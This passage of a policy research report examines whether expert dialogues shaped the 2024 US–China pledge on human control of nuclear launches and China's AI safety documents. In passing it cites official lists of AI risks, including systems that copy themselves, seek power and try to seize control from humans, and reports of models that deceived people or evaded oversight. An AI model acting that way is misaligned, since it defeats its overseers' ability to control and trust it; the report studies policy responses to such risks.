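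Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation helps fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, said in the January 2025 webinar that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". The dates do not support this. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives the date of first publication as 30 August 2024, only 11 weeks before Lima. Official negotiations were already well under way when it was published. The teams had been comparing definitions privately for longer, but the first six terms they discussed were general ones such as "autonomy" and "lethality".

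All four claims come from people or institutions with a stake in Track II, and they are not independent, because three come from Brookings or its funder. Even if they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.2, together they would raise a 25% probability of influence only to 41%.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, credits the diplomats, writing that the statement took "more than a year of negotiation". He called Track II discussions valuable, but no substitute for direct talks between governments, and did not connect them with the Lima statement. He too has a stake in this account, since he led the negotiations. He would know if the dialogue had shaped the American proposal, but he might never have learned what Chinese scholars told Chinese officials, so his silence is only weak evidence that the dialogue had no influence on the Chinese side.

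CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) similarly describes "a year of grinding diplomacy" before Xi agreed. The paper may not be independent confirmation, because it appeared after Sullivan had published his account.

### What Washington already wanted

The American position did not come from the dialogue. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had set up to advise the government, recommended that the government publicly state that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek similar commitments from Russia and China. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* describes human authorisation as existing policy, citing a Pentagon handbook under which any use of nuclear weapons requires the president's explicit authorisation, a rule far older than the dialogue.

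The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify such promises, but thought the promises could still help. A government that fears its rivals are automating their nuclear forces has a reason to automate its own, and less reason if it is confident they are not. The commissioners did not know whether Russia and China shared their concern.

The commissioners mention Track II only in a footnote to their report. They note that Chinese experts had recently taken an active part in several unofficial dialogues on the safety of military AI, and suggest that this might signal a desire for official talks. This supports the claim that Track II encouraged Washington to seek talks with Beijing, but not that it supplied the principle of human control of nuclear weapons.

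In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US Nuclear Posture Review contained much the same commitment, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. In February 2023 the State Department included the commitment in a draft political declaration on military AI and invited other countries to endorse the declaration.

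The State Department had removed the clause by November so that it would not become a "stumbling block" for countries that might otherwise sign, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China*. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's top arms control official, said that many governments had welcomed the clause but that consultations had shown the subject needed much more discussion. She did not name the countries that had objected.

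Meanwhile, in a June 2023 speech, Sullivan had proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include China, agree on measures to reduce nuclear risk. One was to require "a human in the loop for command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons", as the Deccan Herald reported.

That November, days before Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two were about to pledge a ban on AI in the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge but agreed to hold official talks on AI, and Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep discussing nuclear command with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official.

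Sullivan and Wang met in Bangkok in January 2024 (Sun and Liu, 2024, *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*). On 2 May, Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitment to human control of nuclear weapons (The Japan Times, 2024). Sullivan and Wang met again in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, and the Chinese press release mentioned a second round of official AI talks (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*).

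The first round took place in Geneva in May. Paul Scharre, an AI expert at CNAS, said at the time that human control over nuclear weapons seemed "a low bar to clear", but that China's military had not pledged to maintain it (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Sullivan later conceded that the meeting had produced no significant results, though the two sides had identified risks that needed more work.

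Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, was much harsher in the 2026 Brookings podcast. He called the meeting "shambolic" and diplomatically unprepared, and said the two delegations arrived with different expectations of the agenda. Hass takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and was not in government in 2024, so his criticism alone is weak evidence. But Sullivan, who had good reason to make the meeting sound productive, also reported little progress.

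Some observers nonetheless trace the Lima statement to the official talks in Geneva. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) presents it as the most significant advance to follow from those talks, and the newsletter AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue* also links the two. This argument has the same weakness as the Brookings claim, since the talks could have come first without causing the statement. If officials persuaded China, they more likely did so in the talks between Sullivan and Wang than at the Geneva meeting.

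The United States had therefore adopted the principle, committed to it jointly with two allies and asked China to join before Brookings reported that the dialogue had agreed on it. Researchers need to explain why China agreed, and why in November 2024 rather than a year earlier.

The wording narrows the question a little. The table compares what each text reserved for humans.

| Date | Text | What humans must control |
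|---|---|---|
| 2021 | US national security commission's advice | Authorising the use of nuclear weapons |
| 2022 | American, British and French pledge | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| June 2023 | Sullivan's speech | Command, control and deployment |
| April 2024 | Brookings' account of the dialogue | The final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2024 | Dean's appeal to China and Russia | Decisions on deploying nuclear weapons |
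| November 2024 | Lima statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 pledge because it does not cover the steps that inform a decision, such as judging whether a radar warning is real. It resembles what the dialogue had agreed, but this is only weak evidence that the dialogue influenced it. The American commission had proposed an equally narrow promise in 2021, and Dean described the pledge in similarly narrow terms. The Chinese government could also have asked for the narrower version itself if it wanted to keep its options open on early warning.

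### What the dialogue had published

Fu Ying, the former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired the Tsinghua centre, and John Allen, then the president of Brookings, published the first public account of the dialogue in December 2020, after three rounds. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) reported agreement that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law and operate under appropriate human oversight or control, but did not mention decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The American commission published its advice a few months later, so on the public record the commission was the first to propose human control of those decisions.

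The group may have discussed the subject earlier in private. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed its war games, recalled in the January 2025 webinar that the first scenarios had included AI and nuclear use, though participants had wondered whether they were ready for it. She did not give a date.

In January 2024, Hass and Graham Webster, another China specialist, advised the two governments in Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* to seek "tangible early wins" in their new AI talks, such as an understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions. They did not say that Chinese experts had already accepted this, but on 5 April Hass and Kahl wrote for Brookings that the two teams had "built a common understanding" that humans must control the final decision.

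Tsinghua's CISS published its own report on the same nine rounds a day later, *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). It covers the unpredictability of AI, biased algorithms, terrorists, terminology and military scenarios, but not nuclear weapons. The published evidence that Chinese experts had agreed to the principle before Lima therefore comes from the Americans.

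Hass and Kahl probably did not invent the agreement, since their Chinese colleagues kept working with them and could easily have contradicted them. More likely, the agreement was left out because Chinese scholars did not want to announce a nuclear principle that their government had not yet endorsed. If so, Beijing had probably not settled its public position by April 2024.

The date of the experts' agreement matters more than the date of its publication. If they agreed in 2021 or 2022, Chinese officials could have heard the idea from their own experts before Sullivan proposed it in public. If they agreed in late 2023 or early 2024, they may have been following a negotiation that had already begun. American officials had used Track II this way before, to float ideas for restarting military talks. Dated notes from the fourth to the ninth rounds would show when the experts agreed.

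### What Chinese officials and participants have said

No Chinese official appears to have explained publicly why Beijing agreed. In Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text from a summit on military AI in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked how its position had changed. "I can't speak to their decision-making," Sullivan answered. When pressed on whether China had changed its position, he said only that the two countries did not have this agreement at Woodside and now did.

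Three Chinese participants spoke after Kahl in the January 2025 webinar, and none of them claimed credit for the presidents' statement. Xiao Qian said that the experts had identified risks, reached some consensus on military AI and worked on a glossary, but that tension between the two countries had limited their progress. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist, recalled that almost everyone in the war games had stressed keeping a human in the loop. The state newspaper China Daily covered the event in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), which reported Kahl's remarks on the glossary but not those on Lima.

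Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre, wrote in the June 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues that the presidents had reached their consensus after the official talks in Geneva. He described Track II as a "supplementary channel" that builds expert agreement and can eventually support official talks.

The Chinese scholars' silence is very weak evidence that the dialogue had no influence, because they would probably have kept quiet either way. They are less free than American scholars to claim credit. They also have little to gain, and perhaps something to lose, by suggesting that meetings with Americans shaped a decision by Xi on nuclear weapons.

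### Why China agreed in November 2024

China's assent has at least four possible explanations, and more than one may be true.

China's military probably gave up very little by making the promise. According to CNAS, nuclear command systems in both countries still required human decisions in 2022. In February 2024, Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, suggested the same commitment in Axios' *What U.S.–China cooperation on AI could look like*, calling it "not a huge sacrifice" but "meaningful symbolism". Joe Wang, a former National Security Council staff member, told Breaking Defense before the Woodside summit that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree".

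However, China did not agree at Woodside, although the promise would have required no more of its military then than it did a year later. That the promise required so little helps explain why an agreement was possible, but not why it took another year. China also had a diplomatic reason to hesitate. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, according to Sullivan, and by negotiating with Washington on AI and nuclear weapons, China would openly differ from Moscow. Chinese internal assessments would show how much this worried Beijing and whether the military objected. If officials thought from the start that the promise was harmless, the experts had little to persuade them of.

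Bargaining between officials is the explanation that best fits the record. The Americans had asked for this specific commitment, and the participants in a named channel for discussing it met repeatedly between the failure at Woodside and the agreement in Lima. The clause also matches in the two governments' accounts, which suggests that negotiators worked it out. It is unclear whether China got anything in return. Just before the nuclear clause, both governments noted that they had co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI. The co-sponsorship might have been part of a wider exchange of favours, but nobody has said so. Records of the talks between Sullivan and Wang could show when China first accepted the principle, who narrowed the wording and what reasons the Chinese side gave.

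The summit may have helped produce the statement. Lima was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, and Biden wanted to secure the gains of the previous four years before Donald Trump took office, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI*. Xi wanted a smooth transition. A short statement that was easy to agree on and made both governments look responsible suited the occasion. But leaders also wanted results at Woodside, and settled for an agreement to hold talks. A summit can explain when governments announced something, but not why they chose this principle. Dated drafts would help show how much the summit mattered. If Wang had accepted the clause in August, the summit only set the date of the announcement, but if China held out until the final week, the summit may have secured its agreement.

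Track II persuasion is more plausible than its weak documentation suggests, because it could have solved a real problem. Lawfare's article on the failure at Woodside describes "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. The United States had already committed itself to human control, so it was offering China nothing new, and Chinese officials may have wondered whether the proposal had a hidden purpose. Sullivan also described them as inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Chinese experts whom they trusted, and who had discussed the idea with Americans for years, could have told them that it had no hidden purpose.

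The experts had ways to raise the nuclear principle with the government. The Chinese team included two retired senior colonels who had worked at the National Defense University, and Tsinghua CISS acknowledged "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Nobody has produced a briefing note, diary entry or official's recollection showing that any of them did raise it.

The timing also fits poorly with this explanation. The dialogue had been running for four years when China turned the Americans down at Woodside, and China refused the Seoul text about two months before Lima. This doesn't rule out Track II influence, since experts may need years to be heard, and China may have disliked the Seoul text for other reasons, such as the other countries endorsing it or its clauses on other subjects. But these possibilities are not evidence that the dialogue influenced China.

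The United States asked Russia for the same pledge and did not get it, which suggests that an American request was not enough by itself. A defender of Track II could attribute the difference to Chinese experts who had prepared their government to agree, but the comparison is rough. Russia was at war in Ukraine and had suspended parts of its last nuclear treaty with the United States, so it had many other reasons to refuse.

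The agreement required little of either government, and that, together with patient diplomacy and a final summit, is enough to explain it. Track II may still have contributed by making the American request more familiar or less suspicious, but the public record can be explained without it.

### How strong each link is

The table grades the chain from the dialogue to the Lima statement, and ends with Shanahan's claim of necessity.

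| Claim | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The experts discussed human control of nuclear launches before Lima | Almost certain | Brookings' April 2024 account; Schneider's recollection |
| The Chinese participants accepted the principle | Very probable | American account, which no Chinese participant is known to have disputed; Tsinghua's report is silent |
| They told Chinese officials about it | Probable | Retired officers and unnamed members on the team; no record of a briefing |
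| This made officials more willing to accept the American proposal | Possible | A plausible mechanism, but no direct evidence |
| It changed the wording or the date of the statement | Less likely than not | Other sources had the same wording; official talks and the summit explain the date |
| China would not have agreed without Track II | Improbable | Low military cost, and more than a year of direct negotiation |

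A Chinese briefing paper could change the middle of this table. If it showed that a member of the dialogue wrote to Wang's staff in early 2024 urging them to accept the American proposal, and that the staff repeated those arguments to their superiors, then the dialogue probably influenced the officials. To support Shanahan's claim, researchers would also have to show that Sullivan could not have obtained the same sentence by continuing to ask.

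## Timing: scientist dialogues and China's official AI safety documents

China's government and Communist Party have issued a series of AI safety documents since 2017. The publication dates are on record, so researchers can compare them with the dates of the dialogues without relying on anyone's memory. An idea in these documents may have come from a dialogue only if it first appeared in them after that dialogue.

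Publication dates can be misleading because officials finish a text well before they publish it. China published its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, each the day after an IDAIS meeting ended. Officials might have added a phrase overnight, but they could hardly have written and approved a whole document. If IDAIS meetings influenced the 2024 framework, they were almost certainly the earlier ones, in October 2023 and March 2024.

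The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue presents the opposite difficulty. Because it meets in private, an official document that seems to come first may not have.

China also issued official documents so often that some were almost certain to come out soon after a dialogue. Seven of the texts described below appeared between October 2023 and September 2025, with gaps of no more than about seven months. An official text would have followed within half a year of a meeting on almost any date in that period.

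### The official documents in order

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI development plan in July 2017, more than two years before the first Brookings–Tsinghua round. In the plan, the council called for an "AI security supervision and evaluation system" and an "early warning mechanism" (quoted from DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017).

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and only the context shows which one a writer intends, so the translators could equally have written "safety". Wei Dai, a computer engineer, retranslated the passage to read "AI safety supervision and evaluation system" in a comment on fortyeridania's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a post on the forum LessWrong. The State Council mentioned national security, secrecy, jobs and social ethics in this passage, but not machines that escape human control. Elsewhere in the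 plan, it listed "robot alienation" as a problem for international study. Wei Dai guessed that this might mean robots developing alien values, while another commenter relayed a suggestion that it meant people losing their jobs to robots.

In February 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology set up an AI governance committee, according to the South China Morning Post. That June, a month before Brookings first proposed a dialogue to Tsinghua, the committee published principles for making AI *anquan*, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders as "safe/secure". On 25 September 2021 the committee issued longer ethical norms, which CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) translates. The norms include an instruction to "ensure that AI is always under human control" and give people the right to shut down an AI system at any time. The committee specified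 no means of enforcement.

*China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) treats the 2021 norms as the first hint that specific concerns about frontier AI were entering Chinese policy. By then the Brookings–Tsinghua experts had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under human oversight or control, so judging by the dates alone, their dialogue could have had some influence on the norms. But the committee wrote mainly about civilian concerns such as privacy, bias and fairness. Chinese leaders had also talked for years about keeping AI "controllable", though Sheehan thinks they mostly meant national security and the state's own control over the technology.

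On 18 July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, gave a speech to the Security Council. He called for "risk warning and response mechanisms", for preventing "risks beyond human control" and for people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

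Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). In the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the ministry asks developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Sheehan points out that this echoes the 2021 norms and gives them the backing of the top leadership. The IDAIS scientists met at Ditchley Park that month but published nothing until 31 October, so they are unlikely to have shaped the initiative. It does not mention red lines or early warning.

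In January 2024 Premier Li Qiang said at Davos that human control over AI was a red line, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety. In February TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published a technical document on generative AI. The document mostly concerned politically unacceptable, discriminatory or commercially improper content, but the committee also named deception and self-replication as long-term risks.

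In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the decision from its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy about every five years. The Economist, which MIRI quotes, read this as Xi's clearest signal yet that he took "the doomers' concerns seriously". But the State Council had asked for a very similar supervision system in 2017.

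The changes were in the document's rank and the clause's placement. The Central Committee placed it near disaster relief, biosafety and the safety of food and drugs. Sheehan infers that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public rather than AI-generated content, which they covered in a separate section. Later commentaries were less clear. The official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology". Concordia AI notes that the official English translation used "safety", where translators of some earlier documents had used "security". English readers may therefore have seen a sharper break with the past than Chinese readers did.

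TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, from September 2024, was far more explicit. Its list of ethical risks ends with AI that acquires resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries "to seize control from humans". The committee wrote the framework to implement Xi's initiative. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, an official of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had proposed at a TC260 event in November 2023 that the initiative should guide standards development.

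This domestic route helps explain why TC260 wrote a framework, but the initiative contains nothing like the framework's passage on seizing control, which mentions self-replication, power-seeking and self-awareness. Self-replication was in TC260's February document, a month before IDAIS scientists in Beijing made it one of their red lines. The scientists also listed power-seeking, and the framework six months later may be the first official text to include it, so IDAIS could have contributed there. Self-awareness was not one of their red lines, but according to Concordia AI, an industry alliance and a government think tank had launched a Chinese safety test in April 2024 with questions on AI "consciousness".

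In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials, held its second study session on AI. In the official summary, the leaders warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and proposed "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest that the experts behind CnAISDA may have been influencing Xi's thinking.

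The wording is poor evidence for that. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the IDAIS scientists made emergency preparedness one of their three proposals in Venice. But the State Council had asked for AI monitoring and early warning in 2017, Zhang had paired warning with response in 2023, and the Third Plenum had used a similar formula for biosafety. A speechwriter could have assembled the sentence from the Party's own documents. The session is better evidence that AI risk had become more important to the leadership. That change could reflect the experts' work, the success that January of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or both.

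Li Qiang launched the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai that July. MIRI quotes its call for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the plan as stressing international collaboration and building up other countries' capacity.

TC260 issued version 2.0 of its framework on 15 September 2025, with a finer classification of risks and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, think it shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. IDAIS had met four times by then, so it could have contributed to this concern. But TC260's experts could also have read the evidence Anthropic and OpenAI had published of models that deceived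 people or evaded oversight.

The main domestic text of 2026 is a set of trial measures on the ethical review of AI, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments issued on 2 April, according to the machine translation in *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026). An earlier draft would have required institutions to review AI work that might threaten health, dignity, public order or sustainability, according to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*. Xi's 2023 initiative had already called for a system of ethical review, so the measures continue a domestic policy that predates IDAIS's first statement. The year's other main texts, the World AI Conference chair's statement and the agreements between Xi and Trump, came out of international meetings.

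### Four ideas and where they appeared first

The table compares four ideas that IDAIS and Chinese documents share. The dialogue dates are those of public statements.

| Idea | First official appearance | First dialogue appearance | Earlier or competing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Human control as a principle: ethical norms, September 2021. "Risks beyond human control": Zhang, July 2023 | Human control of AI weapons: Brookings–Tsinghua, December 2020. AI escaping control: IDAIS, October 2023 | Bingxing Fang's 2020 warning; Wen Gao's 2021 paper |
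| Red lines | Li Qiang, January 2024 | IDAIS, October 2023 | An established Chinese policy term, as in the "red line" for the minimum area of farmland |
| Early warning | State Council plan, July 2017 | IDAIS, September 2024, as "early warning thresholds" | Chinese policy on disasters and biosafety |
| Safety as a global public good | None identified; the closest is a state-affiliated laboratory's report, July 2024 | IDAIS, October 2023 | The economists' term "public good" |

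Chinese officials had accepted the principle of human control two years before IDAIS existed. The more specific fear that AI might take control for itself first appeared in an official framework in 2024, but Chinese scientists had written about it earlier. Wen Gao of Peking University, who co-wrote the 2021 warning about an intelligence explosion, sits on several government advisory bodies and led the Politburo's first study session on AI. The government therefore already had an adviser who had written about this fear before IDAIS first met.

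Red lines are the best candidate for influence, because Li used the term at Davos less than three months after the first IDAIS statement. In that statement, which appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the scientists asked for "clear red lines" that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them.

However, Li applied it to human control in general, not to a list of dangerous abilities. The previous July, Zhang had called safety "the bottom line that must be upheld" (China Daily, 2023) and had asked for a stop button in the same speech. Li may just have put a familiar label on an existing policy. An official Chinese text that listed specific abilities and required a shutdown for each would be much stronger evidence of influence.

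Early warning was official policy in China seven years before the Venice meeting. Crypto India Magazine's *Top AI Scientists Urge Global Collaboration to Tackle AI Risks* reports that the scientists there discussed "early warning thresholds". A threshold is more exact than a warning system, since someone has to decide in advance which test result should raise the alarm. The dialogue could have added that precision, but so could the May 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI companies promised to set risk thresholds.

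The idea of safety as a global public good spread from the dialogue to Chinese experts but apparently not to the government. In economics, a public good is something people can benefit from without using it up or being able to keep it from others. In the English version of their first statement, the IDAIS scientists called AI safety "a global public good", but the Chinese version uses a phrase that means "common interest".

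The following July, Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published "AI Safety as Global Public Goods". They argued that governments should pay for risk-assessment tools and other safety research and share them widely. The lead drafter was Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has signed two IDAIS statements. IDAIS then used the phrase in the title of its Venice statement, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. So the Chinese report may have drawn on the first IDAIS meeting and then influenced the third. However, the report is not an official text, even though the state supports the laboratory.

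### How CnAISDA came about

The founding of CnAISDA in February 2025 is the only step in this history that researchers have traced in detail. For their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They credit CnAISDA's founding to a small group of well-connected policy entrepreneurs, including Xue, Andrew Yao, the scientist Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

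In their account, scientists' concerns grew from the late 2010s, and international events in 2023 gave the subject legitimacy in China. These included the one-sentence statement on extinction, the first IDAIS statement and the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Some leading Chinese experts began to want one too.

The idea of a Chinese institute became public in June 2024, at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The American physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the first IDAIS statement, raised it, and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The Third Plenum decision followed in July, and some observers took it as a hint that an institute was coming. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then bid for the role. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development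 and Safety Research Network".

By the end of 2024, China had another reason to act. That November, the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes, and China was not among the network's ten initial members, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). CnAISDA debuted three months later at a side event of the Paris summit.

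This sequence suggests that the foreign institutes mattered more than the dialogues. The IDAIS scientists called for a global network of safety research institutions in October 2023, just before Britain and the United States announced their institutes, so the idea could have come from the dialogue. But there was no sign of a Chinese institute for seven months after Bletchley, and when Chinese experts began to discuss one, they had working models abroad to copy. Even without IDAIS, those models and the wish to join the international network would have given Beijing good reason to create something similar.

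Singer and colleagues are cautious about Beijing's motives, concluding that the government's backing "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". CnAISDA's design fits that reading. When they wrote, they could find no dedicated staff or budget, CnAISDA did not test models, and its website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order.

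The experts' own concerns show up more clearly in what CnAISDA works on. When France and India announced their equivalents in January 2025, neither discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. CnAISDA returned to catastrophic risk, the focus of the first institutes. A government that only wanted to take part in international discussions could have copied the French and Indian institutes instead. The experts who built CnAISDA, several of them IDAIS participants, probably explain the difference, though most of them were worried about AI before they joined any dialogue.

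The English version of the initiative that CnAISDA presented at its launch looks like a strong match with IDAIS. It calls on scientists and governments to reach a consensus on "risks and red lines" and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might threaten humanity. The Chinese version doesn't mention thresholds. It calls for warnings about such systems, which is close to what the State Council wanted in 2017. Either the translator added the word for foreign readers, or the Chinese drafters left it out for domestic ones.

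The same short document combines ideas from the scientists' statements with official Chinese language. It repeats the phrase "extensive consultation, joint contribution, and shared benefits" from Xi's 2023 initiative, and its warning about terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals closely follows one that Xi's government had issued.

The initiative also does not show that the government had adopted red lines. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight universities, laboratories and research institutes, some of which belong to ministries, but it is not a government body. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and AI Frontiers reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, has since confirmed this. That support does not commit the government to everything in CnAISDA's documents.

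### Chinese companies' safety commitments

Chinese companies also made safety commitments in 2024. In May, Zhipu AI, a Beijing developer of language models, became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI developers made at the Seoul summit. In December, an industry alliance guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, had agreed to a domestic version. According to Concordia AI, the companies promised to advance "frontier safety and security research" and to take suitable precautions with open-source projects.

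AI Frontiers describes the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring the Seoul ones, which suggests that an official summit was their immediate source. IDAIS may have helped earlier, because Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing two months before the company signed in Seoul. But Zhang may have attended because Zhipu was already interested in safety, and the company's ambitions abroad also gave it commercial reasons to sign.

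In July 2025 companies renewed the commitments under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek did not take part. AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by then. Compliance outside China was also patchy. The spread of these promises is good evidence that foreign ideas reached Chinese companies, but much weaker evidence that they changed what the companies did.

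### Explanations that do not need a dialogue

Research inside China could have produced much of the official language. Chinese institutions published about seven papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, by Concordia AI's count. Scientists usually have more say in policy in China than in the United States, and they fill many of the Chinese government's advisory bodies. This explains, without IDAIS, why human control appeared early and how TC260 knew about self-replication. But the Chinese research is not fully independent of foreign influence. Sheehan notes that Chinese safety papers often build on Western work, and that leading Chinese and Western scientists discussed frontier AI safety at a public forum in Beijing in June 2023, four months before the first IDAIS meeting.

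Competition between ministries explains the number of documents better than their content. The science ministry's committee wrote the 2021 norms, the internet regulator released the 2024 framework, and the industry ministry guided the companies' commitments and led the 2026 ethics measures. Sheehan reports that several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. An agency that wants responsibility for a subject has reason to publish on it early and use the latest vocabulary, whether or not its officials are worried. It also has reason to look for experts who already have ideas, so this competition may have given dialogue participants a chance to influence policy.

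For years the Chinese government's main concern about AI was that it might produce or spread politically unwelcome material. That concern drove the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots between 2021 and 2023, and it takes up a good part of the 2024 framework, which covers "ideological security" and "cognitive warfare". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) notes that the internet regulator that released the framework also wrote most of the earlier rules. But the framework also warns about machines that copy themselves and seek power, and that warning has no obvious use for censorship. Content control explains why China had a regulatory system to which officials could add new risks, but it doesn't explain why they added these particular ones.

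Imitation of foreign institutions explains CnAISDA and the companies' commitments well. It may also explain version 2.0 of the framework, which one Chinese expert praised in China Daily for "further aligning with international norms". It poorly explains documents that predate the foreign models, since China had its supervision and early-warning proposals in 2017 and its human-control norm in 2021, before the first foreign safety institutes were founded in November 2023.

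Because the drafting was closed, researchers cannot separate these explanations any further. The committee that wrote the 2021 norms said it investigated, drafted and consulted, but did not say who proposed the sentence on human control. For the 2024 framework, a few records could settle whether the mention of AI that seeks power came from the IDAIS red lines. If TC260's drafts from before March 2024 already mention it, the red lines were not the source. If the phrase first appears that spring, in comments from an expert who had just attended the Beijing meeting, they probably were.

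## Comparing wording: scientists' proposals and the AI summit declarations

Outsiders know little about how governments drafted the AI summit declarations, but the declarations and the IDAIS statements are public. Researchers can therefore check which of the scientists' proposals appear in the declarations, how closely the wording matches, and whether someone else proposed them first.

### Two ways of comparing texts

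Political scientists who study lobbying and lawmaking often use a method called text reuse, in which a computer searches two documents for shared strings of words. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez used it to find American state laws that copied model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that brings businesses and state legislators together.

Some text-comparison programs look only for identical strings. Others allow for small edits, using a method biologists developed to compare DNA and proteins. Such a program might add two points for each matching word, subtract one for each mismatch, and report the passage with the highest score. In Beijing in March 2024, the IDAIS scientists wrote that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Ten weeks later, ministers in Seoul wrote about AI systems that replicate "without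 explicit human approval or permission". The four shared words score eight points. Adding the next two words would lower the score to six, so the program would report only the four-word match.

That score means little unless researchers also know how rare the phrase is. One way to weight a match is

weight = log₂(1 / p)

where p is the share of comparable documents that contain the phrase. A phrase found in half of all AI policy documents has a weight of 1, while a phrase found in one document in 1,024 has a weight of 10. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" would get a low weight, because the leaders at Seoul used it themselves and also cited a United Nations resolution with the same words in its title. The weight of "without explicit human approval" depends on how many people were writing it in early 2024, which nobody seems to have measured.

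Checking for reused text can expose copying that nobody admits to, but it misses ideas that officials put into their own words. It also works poorly across languages, a serious drawback when half the participants write in Chinese. And it cannot show whether one text drew on the other or both drew on a third.

Preference attainment avoids the problem of paraphrase. Researchers list a group's demands and score each one, for example 1 if the government met it in full, 0.5 if it met it in part and 0 if it ignored it. The score measures success, not influence, because a group can get what it wants when officials wanted the same thing anyway, which political scientists call luck. A group can also raise its score by asking only for what it expects to get, while a group that wins one of ten ambitious demands will score badly even if nobody else could have won it.

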